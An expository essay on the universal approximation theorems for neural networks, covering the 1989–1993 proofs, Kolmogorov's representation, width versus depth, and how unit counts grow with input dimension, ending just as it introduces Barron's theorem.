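# Whether one hidden layer is enough: the universal approximation theorems and what they leave out about depth, memory and learning

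## What a one-hidden-layer network is, and what it could mean for one to suffice

The universal approximation theorems are mathematical results about what neural networks can compute. A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. Training means changing the adjustable numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones. One or more "hidden" layers of simple units sit between the input and the output. The best-known theorems, which several groups proved around 1989, show that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as anyone likes. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, presented the result as settling an open question about what this class of networks can represent.

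Most networks that engineers use still have many hidden layers. Either the extra layers are a convenience, or the theorems leave out something that matters. Finding out which requires a precise definition of "enough".

### The formula, and a network small enough to work out by hand

A one-hidden-layer network with n units computes

f(x) = a₁ s(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ s(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙ s(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c

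or, in short form, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c. The input x is a list of d numbers. Unit j has its own list of d weights, wⱼ, and the dot in wⱼ·x means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the products. The unit then adds a constant bⱼ, its bias, and applies s, the activation function, which is a fixed function of one variable and the same for every unit. The network multiplies the result of each unit by an output weight aⱼ, adds all of these together, and adds an output constant c. The number of units, n, is the width of the layer. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes the formula without c, and little hangs on the difference, since a unit whose weights are all zero puts out a constant anyway.

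Two activation functions are especially common. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, t), which is zero when t is negative and t otherwise. Ye points out that s must not be a straight line. A weighted sum of straight-line functions is another straight-line function, so the hidden layer would add nothing.

Now take one input (d = 1), two ReLU units, weights 1 and −1, both output weights 1, and every constant zero. The network is

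f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

At x = 3 the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so f(3) = 3. At x = −2 the first gives 0 and the second gives 2, so f(−2) = 2. The network computes the absolute value |x| exactly for every x. One ReLU unit cannot do this, because its output is flat on one side of its kink, and |x| slopes on both sides.

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Each of the n hidden units has d weights, one bias and one output weight, and the network has one output constant, so the total is n(d + 2) + 1. The absolute-value network has 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 parameters. Three of them are zero, and Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, count only the non-zero ones when they define the size of a network, so by their definition it has size 4. The choice of count can change the number in a theorem but seldom changes its general conclusion.

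Petersen and Zech also warn that many settings of the parameters give the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's weight and bias and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. A claim that some function "needs" a hundred units therefore means that no setting of the parameters can produce it with ninety-nine. This is why proofs of such claims are much harder to find than constructions like the one above.

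### Where the question came from

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of network. A perceptron is a unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. A single perceptron cannot compute even the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. To compute exclusive-or, it must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1, so b and w₁ + w₂ + b are both zero or less, and so is their sum. But that sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which cannot be both positive and zero or less, so no choice of weights and b works.

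A hidden layer removes the obstacle. Two ReLU units are enough to compute XOR, because max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Liu (2023) shows in *Reading Perceptrons*, a close reading of the book's mathematics, that most of the theorems concern machines with a hidden layer whose units stay fixed while training adjusts only the output unit. The common retelling of the book as a proof that neural networks cannot compute exclusive-or is therefore not quite accurate. One of the central results is about parity, the question whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a machine with a fixed hidden layer can compute parity only if at least one hidden unit is connected to every input. A recognizer whose hidden units each look at only a small patch of an image therefore cannot compute it.

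According to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Minsky and Papert had themselves pointed out that a large enough layer of hidden units can always recode the inputs so that the desired outputs become possible. Researchers still needed a way to find the weights. Networks without hidden units had a simple learning rule that was guaranteed to succeed whenever a solution existed, but no rule as good was known for networks with hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues proposed backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards from the output through the hidden units and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. It lacked the earlier rule's guarantee but mostly worked in their simulations, and essentially the same method is still in use.

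Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, start from Minsky and Papert's negative results and ask whether the recent successes of multilayer networks reflected a general capability or were flukes, helped by selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. Earlier work had achieved adequate approximations with two hidden layers, but whether one was enough remained an open question.

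### Adding a layer, and counting layers

A second hidden layer takes the outputs of the first, h₁, …, hₙ, as its inputs. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a bias and applies s, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the results. For instance, if the first stage is the absolute-value network, two units in the second layer can compute max(0, |x| − 1) and max(0, 1 − |x|), which add up to the absolute value of |x| − 1. The second layer has folded the V-shaped graph of |x| into a W.

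With two or more hidden layers, the number of parameters grows faster than the number of units. Ye gives the count for d inputs and two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂ as (d + 1)n₁ + (n₁ + 1)n₂ + (n₂ + 1). With three inputs and widths of four and five, that comes to 16 + 25 + 6 = 47. The count includes the product n₁n₂ because every unit in the second layer has a separate weight for every unit in the first. With ten inputs, a network with two hidden layers of a thousand units each has over a million parameters, while one with a single hidden layer of two thousand units has 24,001. A deep network may therefore have more parameters than a shallow one even if it has fewer units.

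Researchers disagree on how to count layers, which causes confusion. Petersen and Zech count only the hidden ones, so a one-hidden-layer network has depth one. *Lecture Notes* (2023), an introduction to network architectures, also counts the output, so a network with three hidden layers has depth four. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (2022) follows the same convention, with L layers meaning L − 1 hidden layers, as do Hornik and colleagues, whose one-hidden-layer networks therefore have two layers. Rumelhart and colleagues counted the input as well, so their "two-layer" network has no hidden units and cannot compute exclusive-or, while the "two-layer" network of Hornik and colleagues, four years later, is a universal approximator. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a long review, concludes that no definition of depth is generally accepted.

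From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers. Some authors also count the output layer, so their results for "depth k" appear here as results about k − 1 hidden layers.

### Close in what sense, and to what kind of function

The target is the function that the network is supposed to reproduce. The strictest common measure of the difference between the network and the target is the uniform error, the largest gap anywhere on the region. If the target is |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 and the network always outputs ½, the uniform error is ½, which occurs at 0 and at both ends. The mean-square error is less strict. It is the average of the squared gap over some stated distribution of inputs. If all inputs in the interval are equally likely, the same network has a mean-square error of 1/12.

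The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the target is zero on the interval from 0 to 1 except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.003. A network that always outputs zero has a uniform error of 1 but a mean-square error of only 0.001 when the inputs are spread evenly over the interval. Small uniform error guarantees small mean-square error, but the reverse is not true. A proof that a network can approximate a function is therefore stronger when it uses uniform error, and a proof that it cannot is stronger when it uses mean-square error. Mean-square error also depends on the distribution of inputs, so if most of them fall on the spike, the same network has a large error by that measure too.

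How hard a target function is to approximate depends partly on how steep it gets. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its value can change per unit change of input. It is 1 for |x|, 5 for 5x and 10 for sin(10x). The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has none, because it is infinitely steep at zero. Bernstein, in the 2024 MIT lecture *Approximation Theory*, draws the constant as a cone. If the constant is L, the graph must stay between the lines of slope L and −L through any of its points. The smaller the constant, the more closely the target's values at a few points determine its values in between.

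The last notion, the ridge function, describes the units themselves and varies in only one direction, like a sheet of corrugated iron. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (Ismailov, 2020) defines it as any function g(a·x), where a is a fixed direction and g is a function of one variable. Its value is therefore constant along every line (or, in more dimensions, every flat slice) perpendicular to a. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² is a ridge function, and x₁² + x₂² is a sum of two ridge functions but not one itself. The name comes from Logan and Shepp's work on tomography, the reconstruction of an object from its X-ray shadows.

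Each hidden unit computes a ridge function, since s(w·x + b) depends on x only through w·x. A one-hidden-layer network is therefore a sum of ridges, each running from one side of the region to the other. To make a bump in one spot and nothing elsewhere, the network has to add ridges in many directions that reinforce each other at that spot and cancel everywhere else. This is awkward in two dimensions and may be infeasible in a hundred, depending on the target.

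### Six questions in one

Much of the disagreement over whether one hidden layer is enough comes from treating it as a single question. Bernstein divides it into three: whether a suitable network exists, whether training can find it, and whether it works on data it was not trained on. Petersen and Zech organize their book around the same division. Finer distinctions help when judging particular cases.

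1. Can a one-hidden-layer network approximate the target at all, to any accuracy?
2. Can it do so with a feasible number of units? Feasible usually means that the number grows like a fixed power of the number of inputs. With a hundred inputs, d² is ten thousand and 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰, more units than anyone will ever build.
3. Can it compute the target exactly? Two ReLU units do this for |x|. No number of them does it for x², because a ReLU network's graph consists of finitely many flat pieces and a parabola has none.
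4. Does it fit within feasible memory? This depends on the number of parameters and also on how many digits each one needs.
5. Can it learn the target from a feasible number of examples? A network can fit all of its training data and still be wrong everywhere else.
6. Does a training method that works in practice find the right parameters? With hidden units the error is in general not a simple bowl-shaped function of the parameters, so a method that keeps going downhill may stop somewhere that is not the bottom.

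A yes to the first question matters less than it may seem. Bernstein points out that polynomials and the set of all Python programs are also universal approximators, yet people do not usually do machine learning with either. Hornik and colleagues wrote that their theorems did not address how many units a given accuracy requires, and that failures in applications would have to come from poor learning (question 6), too few units (question 2), or a target that the inputs do not fully determine.

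The fourth question goes back at least to Minsky and Papert. Liu reports that they devoted a chapter to the size of the coefficients in their machines, and found cases where the coefficients grow faster than exponentially with the number of inputs. They objected that a machine can hardly be making an abstraction if its coefficients take more memory than a list of all the figures it is meant to recognize.

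Answering one question sometimes answers another. If every adequate network needs 10³⁰ units, then none will fit in memory and no training method will produce one. But a failure of training doesn't show that an adequate network must be large, since a small one may exist that the method didn't find. Each of the following sections covers one case, usually a particular kind of target, and explains which of the six questions it answers.

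## Any continuous function: the universal approximation theorems of 1989 to 1993

Of the six questions, only one has a complete and general answer: whether a one-hidden-layer network can approximate the target at all, whatever the cost. For continuous targets on a bounded region the answer is yes, with almost any activation function. Cybenko proved it for activation functions that he called sigmoidal, meaning that s(t) approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. The logistic function is sigmoidal, and so is a function that wobbles on its way up. His theorem, in the notation used here, is this:

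Let s be a continuous sigmoidal function. For every continuous function f on the cube of points whose d coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and for every error ε greater than 0, there exist a number of units n and weights aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ such that

|a₁ s(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ s(wₙ·x + bₙ) − f(x)| < ε

for every x in the cube.

The order of the phrases matters. The target and the error come before n, so a harder target or a smaller error may need more units. The point x comes last, so a single network has to be within ε everywhere at once, which is the uniform error. If "there exist a number of units n" came first, one size of network would have to serve for all targets and all errors. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, points out that the usual proofs let n grow without showing that it has to. A separate proof settles the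 matter for two or more inputs: no fixed n is enough there, whatever continuous activation function one chooses. (With one input, a few specially built functions do get by with a fixed n.)

### One input: a staircase

The theorem is easy to see for a single input. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) both start with step units, which output 1 when the input is at or above a threshold and 0 when it is below. Suppose the target f has Lipschitz constant L on [0, 1]. Let n be L/ε, rounded up, and put the thresholds at 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. The unit at 0 gets the output weight f(0). Every later unit gets the change in f since the previous threshold, so the unit at j/n gets f(j/n) − f((j − 1)/n).

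When x lies between j/n and (j + 1)/n, the units with thresholds up to j/n are on and the others are off. The network's output is

f(0) + [f(1/n) − f(0)] + … + [f(j/n) − f((j − 1)/n)] = f(j/n),

because everything in the middle cancels. Since x is at most 1/n away from j/n, f(x) differs from f(j/n) by at most L/n, which is at most ε.

Take f(x) = sin(2πx) and ε = 0.1. The slope is never steeper than L = 2π, so L/ε is about 62.83 and 63 units are enough. The units at 0, 1/63 and 2/63 have output weights 0, 0.0996 and 0.0986. At x = 0.02 only the first two are on, so the network outputs 0.0996, while the sine is 0.1253. The gap is 0.026, well within the allowed 0.1.

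This target needs fewer than sixty-three steps. Sutherland notes that fewer units are needed where the function is nearly flat if a new step is added only when the target has moved by ε since the last one. The sine rises by 1, falls by 2 and rises by 1 again, a total movement of 4, so about forty steps are enough.

Most networks use smooth units instead of step units, but a logistic unit with a very large weight is nearly a step. For example, s(1000t) is below 0.0001 at t = −0.01 and above 0.9999 at t = 0.01. In the narrow zone where the unit's output is not close to 0 or 1, the error stays small as long as each stair is low. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, used this idea in a proof for functions of one input, starting from a staircase whose stairs are all lower than a quarter of the allowed error.

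### Several inputs: why boxes take a second hidden layer

Many introductions explain universal approximation by adding up boxes, like the bars of a bar chart. With one input, two step units make a box. The first turns on at the left edge, and the second, which has a negative output weight, turns on at the right edge and cancels the first from there on.

With two inputs this no longer works. A step unit is then 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other, and subtracting one step unit from a parallel one gives a strip that runs all the way across the input region. To mark the small square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, we can add four step units, which turn on when x₁ ≥ 0.4, when x₁ ≤ 0.6, when x₂ ≥ 0.4 and when x₂ ≤ 0.6. Inside the small square all four are on and their sum is 4. Directly above, below or to either side of it, the sum is 3, and diagonally away from it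 the sum is 2. The sum therefore forms a raised square in the middle of a cross whose arms reach the edge of the region.

Feeding the sum into another step unit with threshold 3.5 removes the arms. That unit is 1 inside the small square and 0 everywhere else, but its inputs are the outputs of other hidden units, so it belongs to a second hidden layer. With d inputs, the same construction uses 2d units per box and a threshold of 2d − ½. Sutherland gives a ReLU version and lists its drawbacks: it controls only the average error, uses very large weights, and needs a number of boxes that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

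A one-hidden-layer network cannot cut off the arms after the sum, so it can only cancel them by adding more ridges. This was roughly the state of knowledge in 1988. Cybenko had just given a constructive proof for two hidden layers. According to Augustine's *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems* (2024), Irie and Miyake had shown that one hidden layer is enough if it has infinitely many units. Nobody had a general proof for one hidden layer with a finite number of units.

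### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko closed the gap with a proof by contradiction, which never builds a network.

One-hidden-layer networks with activation function s can compute a certain set of functions if their width is unlimited. This set contains the sum of any two of its functions, because the units of both networks can be placed side by side in one network, and it contains any multiple of its functions. The closure of the set also includes every function that these networks can approximate as closely as desired in uniform error. Proving the theorem means showing that the closure contains every continuous function on the cube, and the proof starts by supposing that it does not.

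A plane through the origin does not fill three-dimensional space, so there is a direction perpendicular to it. Every point on the plane has coordinate zero along that direction, and every point off the plane has a nonzero coordinate. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives an analogous result for spaces of functions. If the closure of the set of networks is missing some continuous function, there is a rule T that assigns a number T(h) to each continuous function h, respects sums and multiples, and is zero for every network but not for every continuous function.

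**Riesz.** The Riesz representation theorem describes what T looks like. It is a weighted total of the values of h over the cube, T(h) = ∫ h(x) dμ(x), where μ is a signed measure, a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the points of the cube. Since T gives zero for every network, it gives zero for every single unit:

∫ s(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for all w and b.

For an example of such a T with one input, let μ put weight 1 at x = 0, weight −2 at x = ½ and weight 1 at x = 1, so that T(h) = h(0) − 2h(½) + h(1). If s(t) = t, every unit computes a straight line, and T gives zero for all of them. But T(x²) = 0 − ½ + 1 = ½, so these networks cannot approximate x² to arbitrary accuracy. Since the absolute values of the weights add up to 4, every straight line differs from x² by at least ½ ÷ 4 = ⅛ somewhere on the interval. The same T does not give zero for all step units. A step at 0.75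 has the values 0, 0 and 1 at the three points, so T gives 1.

Cybenko calls s discriminatory if the zero measure is the only μ against which every unit integrates to zero. For such an s, T cannot exist because it would be zero on all continuous functions, so the closure contains every continuous function. It remains to show that every continuous sigmoidal function is discriminatory.

He begins by making the units steeper. As λ grows, s(λ(w·x + b) + c) approaches 1 where w·x + b > 0, approaches 0 where w·x + b < 0, and stays at s(c) on the flat boundary where w·x + b = 0. In the limit, μ's weight on the side where w·x + b > 0 plus s(c) times its weight on the boundary is zero. Letting c go to plus and minus infinity makes s(c) approach 1 and 0, so μ has zero total weight on every half of the cube that a flat cut produces, with or without the boundary. This does not yet prove that μ is zero,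 because positive and negative weight could cancel within each half.

**The Fourier step.** Subtracting one half-space from another with the same direction w leaves a slab between two parallel cuts, and μ has zero total weight on the slab too. Weighted sums of thin slabs can approximate any bounded function of w·x, including sines and cosines, so ∫ cos(w·x) dμ(x) and ∫ sin(w·x) dμ(x) are both zero in every direction and at every frequency. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, and a measure whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere is itself zero, which contradicts the assumption that μ is nonzero. The reasoning resembles that of a CT scan, which recovers an object from its totals along slices in all directions, so if all the totals are zero, there is no object.

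The argument doesn't give a value for n or any of the weights, but it does extend to classification. If the cube is divided into finitely many numbered regions, some one-hidden-layer network comes within ε of the right number everywhere except on a set of volume at most ε. Some exceptions are unavoidable, because the network is continuous and the region numbers jump. Cybenko adds that this result limits the volume of the misclassified points but doesn't determine where they are. For a single closed region, he shows that the mistakes can also be confined to a thin band just outside it.

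### Two other proofs from the same year

Hornik and colleagues reached nearly the same result through the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which gives conditions under which a family of continuous functions on a closed and bounded region can approximate every continuous function on that region. The family must contain all sums, products and constant multiples of its members. For any two points, some member must take different values at them, and at each point some member must be non-zero.

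One-hidden-layer networks fail on products, since the product of two logistic units is not in general a finite sum of logistic units. Hornik and colleagues therefore start with networks that may also multiply the outputs of their units, and to these the theorem applies directly. Then they choose the cosine as the activation function, because

cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B)

turns every product back into a sum. So plain sums of cosine units can approximate everything. Finally they replace each cosine, over the bounded range that matters, with a sum of the units they really want. That is a problem with one input, and a staircase solves it. Sutherland shortens the route by using exponentials, whose products are again exponentials without any identity.

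This approach requires an activation function that never decreases, a condition Cybenko's approach does not need, but it allows the function to jump. It therefore covers step units in uniform error, whereas Cybenko's paper covers them only in average error. Hornik and colleagues also extend the result to practically any target function, continuous or not, if large errors are allowed on a set of inputs that is very unlikely to occur.

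Of the three proofs, Funahashi's comes closest to giving a procedure for building the network. He starts from Irie and Miyake's formula, which expresses the target function as an integral over infinitely many hidden units. The formula requires an activation function with a finite area under its graph, but a sigmoidal function stays near 1 for all large inputs, so its area is infinite. Funahashi therefore subtracts one shifted copy of the function from another, s(t + α) − s(t − α), which leaves a bump of finite area. He then cuts the integral off at a large but finite range and replaces it with a finite sum, in which each term is one bump made from two ordinary hidden units.

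### Which activation functions work

The theorems of 1989 all concern activation functions that level off on both sides. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that this shape is not necessary. Following Cybenko's argument, he proved that every bounded function that is not constant is discriminatory. Any continuous activation function that meets these two conditions therefore works, including the sine. Hornik concluded that the layered architecture, and not the choice of activation function, makes networks universal, but he warned that different activation functions may perform very differently on a particular learning problem.

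ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's theorem does not cover it directly. But max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Two ReLU units can therefore act as one sigmoidal unit, so ReLU networks are also universal approximators.

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed that one-hidden-layer networks with a continuous activation function can approximate every continuous function on every closed and bounded region if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

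The easy half of the proof is showing that polynomials fail. If s(t) = t², each unit computes (w·x + b)², a polynomial of degree at most two, and so does any sum of such units. With one input, even a million units can produce only a parabola, and every parabola differs from x³ by at least ¼ somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. If s is a polynomial of higher degree, the network's output is still limited to that degree.

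For the other half, suppose first that s is smooth and that there is one input. The expression

[s((w + h)x + b) − s(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two units. As h shrinks, it approaches the derivative of s(wx + b) with respect to the weight w, which is x s′(wx + b). At w = 0 this is x times the number s′(b). Differentiating k times gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of s at b. Because s is not a polynomial, some b makes that derivative non-zero, and dividing by it leaves xᵏ. So networks can approximate every power of x, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem of 1885 polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval.

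It works with actual numbers. For the logistic function, 40 (s(0.1x) − ½) is close to x, and at x = 1 it equals 0.999. For x² one has to move away from b = 0, where the second derivative of the logistic function happens to be zero. At b = 1,

−1101 [s(1 + 0.1x) − 2s(1) + s(1 − 0.1x)]

gives 0.999 at x = 1. The middle term is a constant, so two units are enough. Using 0.01 instead of 0.1 makes the approximation better and raises the factor to about 110,000. The network then computes a moderate number as the tiny difference of nearly equal ones, multiplied by a huge weight, and each weight needs more digits. A proof that counts only units does not show this cost.

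Leshno and colleagues go from one input to several by using the fact that sums of ridge functions g(a·x) can approximate any continuous function of several inputs. Each g has one variable, so a group of hidden units can approximate it. Leshno and colleagues remark that finding the ridges seems to be the harder part of the problem. Activation functions with kinks or jumps, such as ReLU, have no derivatives at some points. For these, they first smooth the activation function s by averaging shifted copies of it, which a network can do, and then show that the smoothed versions can all be polynomials only if s itself is a polynomial.

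The bias is necessary in general. Without it, networks of sine units compute only functions with f(−x) = −f(x), so they cannot approximate the cosine on the interval from −1 to 1, however many units they have. Mukherjee and Talukdar mention that Allan Pinkus, one of the four who proved the 1993 theorem, later credited the result to Laurent Schwartz, who obtained it in 1944, before anyone asked the question about networks.

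| Theorem | Condition on the activation function | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cybenko, 1989 | continuous, with limits 0 and 1 | Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems |
| Funahashi, 1989 | continuous, bounded, increasing | integral formula cut down to a finite sum |
| Hornik and colleagues, 1989 | never decreasing, with limits 0 and 1; jumps allowed | Stone–Weierstrass theorem |
| Hornik, 1991 | continuous, bounded, not constant | Cybenko's argument with more Fourier analysis |
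| Leshno and colleagues, 1993 | continuous, not a polynomial (necessary and sufficient) | derivatives, Weierstrass's theorem, ridge functions |

### Kolmogorov's exact formula

An older theorem looks stronger than any of these. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov, after related work by Vladimir Arnold, proved that every continuous function of d variables on the cube has the form

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ_q Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qd(x_d)), with q running from 1 to 2d + 1,

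where all the Φ's and φ's are continuous functions of one variable. The formula is exact, and the number of terms is fixed in advance. Multiplication gives an idea of how addition can do the work of other operations: xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²), which uses only sums and functions of one variable. Ismailov describes the formula as a network with two hidden layers, of d(2d + 1) and 2d + 1 units. For two inputs that is ten and five.

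In the late 1980s some researchers, including Robert Hecht-Nielsen, cited this as evidence of what neural networks can do. Hornik and colleagues objected that it "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications". The inner functions φ are the same for every target, but the outer functions Φ change with the target and may be as hard to describe as f itself. A neural network, by contrast, has one activation function and adapts only its weights. The inner functions are also not smooth in general. Cybenko thought that demanding an exact representation from finite sums of one fixed function was "asking for too much". Funahashi notes that logistic units cannot represent every continuous function exactly, because any finite sum of them is smooth and so cannot equal a function with a kink, such as |x|.

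Funahashi connected the two kinds of theorem by replacing each of Kolmogorov's one-variable functions with a group of sigmoidal units, which gave another proof that two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function. More recently, designers of "Kolmogorov–Arnold networks" have based their networks on Kolmogorov's formula and train the one-variable functions themselves. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, it is not yet clear how these networks compare with ordinary ones in accuracy or number of parameters.

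### Narrow and deep instead of shallow and wide

The theorems above allow a single hidden layer to be as wide as needed, but there are also versions for networks with a fixed width and as many layers as needed.

A construction with ReLU units and a width of d + 2 shows why this works. Any one-hidden-layer network with n units can be rebuilt as a deep network that computes those units one per layer. In each layer of the new network, d units pass the inputs on unchanged, which ReLU does as long as the inputs are not negative. Another unit computes one of the original hidden units, and the last keeps a running total, with a constant added so that it stays positive. The total is complete after n + 1 layers.

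One unit fewer is enough for a single output. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that the minimum width is then d + 1, both for ReLU (a result of Hanin and Sellke from 2017) and for leaky ReLU, a variant that slopes gently instead of being flat for negative t. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) extends the lower limit to every continuous activation function that never changes direction. At width d or less, no depth is enough. With one input, a network of width one feeds one such function into the next, so the result never changes direction either and must differ from |x| by at least ½ somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. ReLU networks of width one are even more limited, since Augustine shows that their graphs can have at most two folds. With two inputs and width two, the obstacle is topological. For instance, no such network can be close to 0 at the centre of a circle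 and close to 1 everywhere on the circle.

The threshold changes with several outputs or other activation functions, as Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025) explain in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*. Sutherland notes that even polynomial activation functions can become admissible, because each further layer of t² units doubles the degree.

So width alone is enough, and so is depth alone once the layers have a small minimum width. Universality therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The sideways network has about d + 2 times as many units as the network it copies. Funahashi recognized in 1989 that the interesting question was whether networks with more hidden layers could reach the same error with fewer units or connections, and left it to future research.

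### What the theorems do not promise

The theorems are beyond dispute, and computers have now checked proofs of them. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) contains a constructive proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and *TorchLean* (2026) contains a proof for ReLU networks in Lean. Most misunderstandings come from assuming the theorems prove more than they do.

People often forget that the theorems apply only on a bounded region. The 63-unit staircase for the sine outputs −0.0996 at every x beyond 62/63, while the sine keeps oscillating. No other network of the same kind would do much better, because far enough out in either direction, a finite sum of sigmoidal units approaches a constant and a finite ReLU network becomes a straight line. The region must also include its boundary. The function 1/x is continuous for x strictly between 0 and 1, but it grows without limit near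 0, and no finite sum of logistic units can approximate it there.

Another misreading is to take the theorems as a statement about training. They establish that the weights exist but give no method for finding them from examples. Sutherland points out that finding the weights with the smallest training error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit with squared error, so no known algorithm handles every case in reasonable time. *A Closer Look at the Approximation Capabilities of Neural Networks* (Chong, 2020) shows that suitable biases and output weights exist even if the input weights of the hidden units are drawn at random and frozen, provided there are enough units. Chong adds that this does not show whether such a network can learn.

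Hornik and colleagues claimed too much when they concluded from their theorem that the successes of neural networks were not flukes. Decision trees, which sort inputs by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, are also universal, as are polynomials and Python programs. Sutherland remarks that people seldom say decision trees can do anything. Some network closely approximates a very clever person's answers to all messages of up to 128,000 bytes, and so does some unimaginably large decision tree. Universality therefore cannot explain why one works better than the other.

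Hornik and colleagues had left open how many units an approximation needs. Cybenko suspected "quite strongly" that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would "require astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the resources needed as inputs are added, which also affects other methods of approximation. He asked which properties of a target function determine how many units are needed to approximate it.

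## Smooth functions in many dimensions: how many units are needed

Cybenko's guess that astronomical numbers of units would be needed is correct for a large class of functions, those with limited steepness and no other structure. Counting the cells of a grid shows how fast the number of units grows.

Suppose the target has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and Lipschitz constant 1, where the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate. We can divide the input region into cells of side 0.2 and store the target's value at the centre of each. Every point in a cell is within 0.1 of its centre, so the stored value is within 0.1 of the target throughout the cell. This takes 5ᵈ cells, which is 5 for one input, 25 for two, about 9.8 million for ten and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for a hundred. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation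 to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls this kind of construction essentially a lookup table. A network that adds up boxes needs one unit in its second hidden layer for every entry in the table.

A cleverer method cannot avoid the problem. A target function can have a pyramid of height 0.1 in every cell, with each pyramid pointing either up or down. All of these functions obey the limit on steepness, and an approximation with a uniform error below 0.1 must get the direction of every pyramid right. With ten inputs, any method that works for all such targets must be able to reproduce every combination of 9.8 million independent up-or-down choices.

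### What ordinary smoothness saves

Functions smoother than the sharp-edged pyramids take fewer parameters to approximate, but the number stays large unless they are very smooth. In *Optimal nonlinear approximation* (1989), DeVore, Howard and Micchelli worked out the best possible trade-off between parameters and error for functions with k bounded derivatives. Reaching an error ε for every such function takes on the order of ε^(−d/k) parameters. With d = 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰⁰ for k = 1, 10⁵⁰ for k = 2 and 10¹⁰ for k = 10. The number becomes manageable only when k is comparable to d, and even then the formula leaves out a factor that depends on d and k and may be enormous.

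The result assumes that the parameters depend continuously on the target, so that a slight change in the target changes them only slightly. The lookup table satisfies this assumption. Without it, a single parameter could store all ten million values, written one after another as the digits of one number. Counting parameters would then mean little, so *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) also counts bits.

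For one hidden layer, there is a lower bound that doesn't need the continuity assumption. Vitaly Maiorov proved in 1999 that, for the worst function with k derivatives, the root-mean-square error of a sum of n ridge functions is at least of order n^(−k/(d−1)). His theorem lets every unit have its own one-variable function, so the bound covers every activation function. With a hundred inputs, k = 1 and an error of 0.1, it gives about 10⁹⁹ units, up to a constant factor. Deep networks also need exponentially many parameters in the worst case (*Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space*, 2026).

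### Barron's theorem

Cybenko had asked which properties of a target function determine the number of units needed. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found one that uses the function's Fourier transform and doesn't require counting derivatives. The Fourier transform writes a function as a sum of waves of the form A cos(ω·x + θ). Here ω is a list of d numbers that gives the wave's direction, and the length of ω, written |ω|, is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers and gives the frequency. A is the amplitude, and θ shifts the wave sideways.

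Barron's constant C is the total of amplitude times frequency over all the waves. For 3 cos(2x₁) + cos(3x₁ + 4x₂), the frequencies are 2 and 5, so C = 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Most functions need a continuous range of waves, and the total becomes an integral,

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

where f̂(ω) is the Fourier transform of f. Since no wave is steeper than its amplitude times its frequency, C is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. It can be far larger. The theorem is this:

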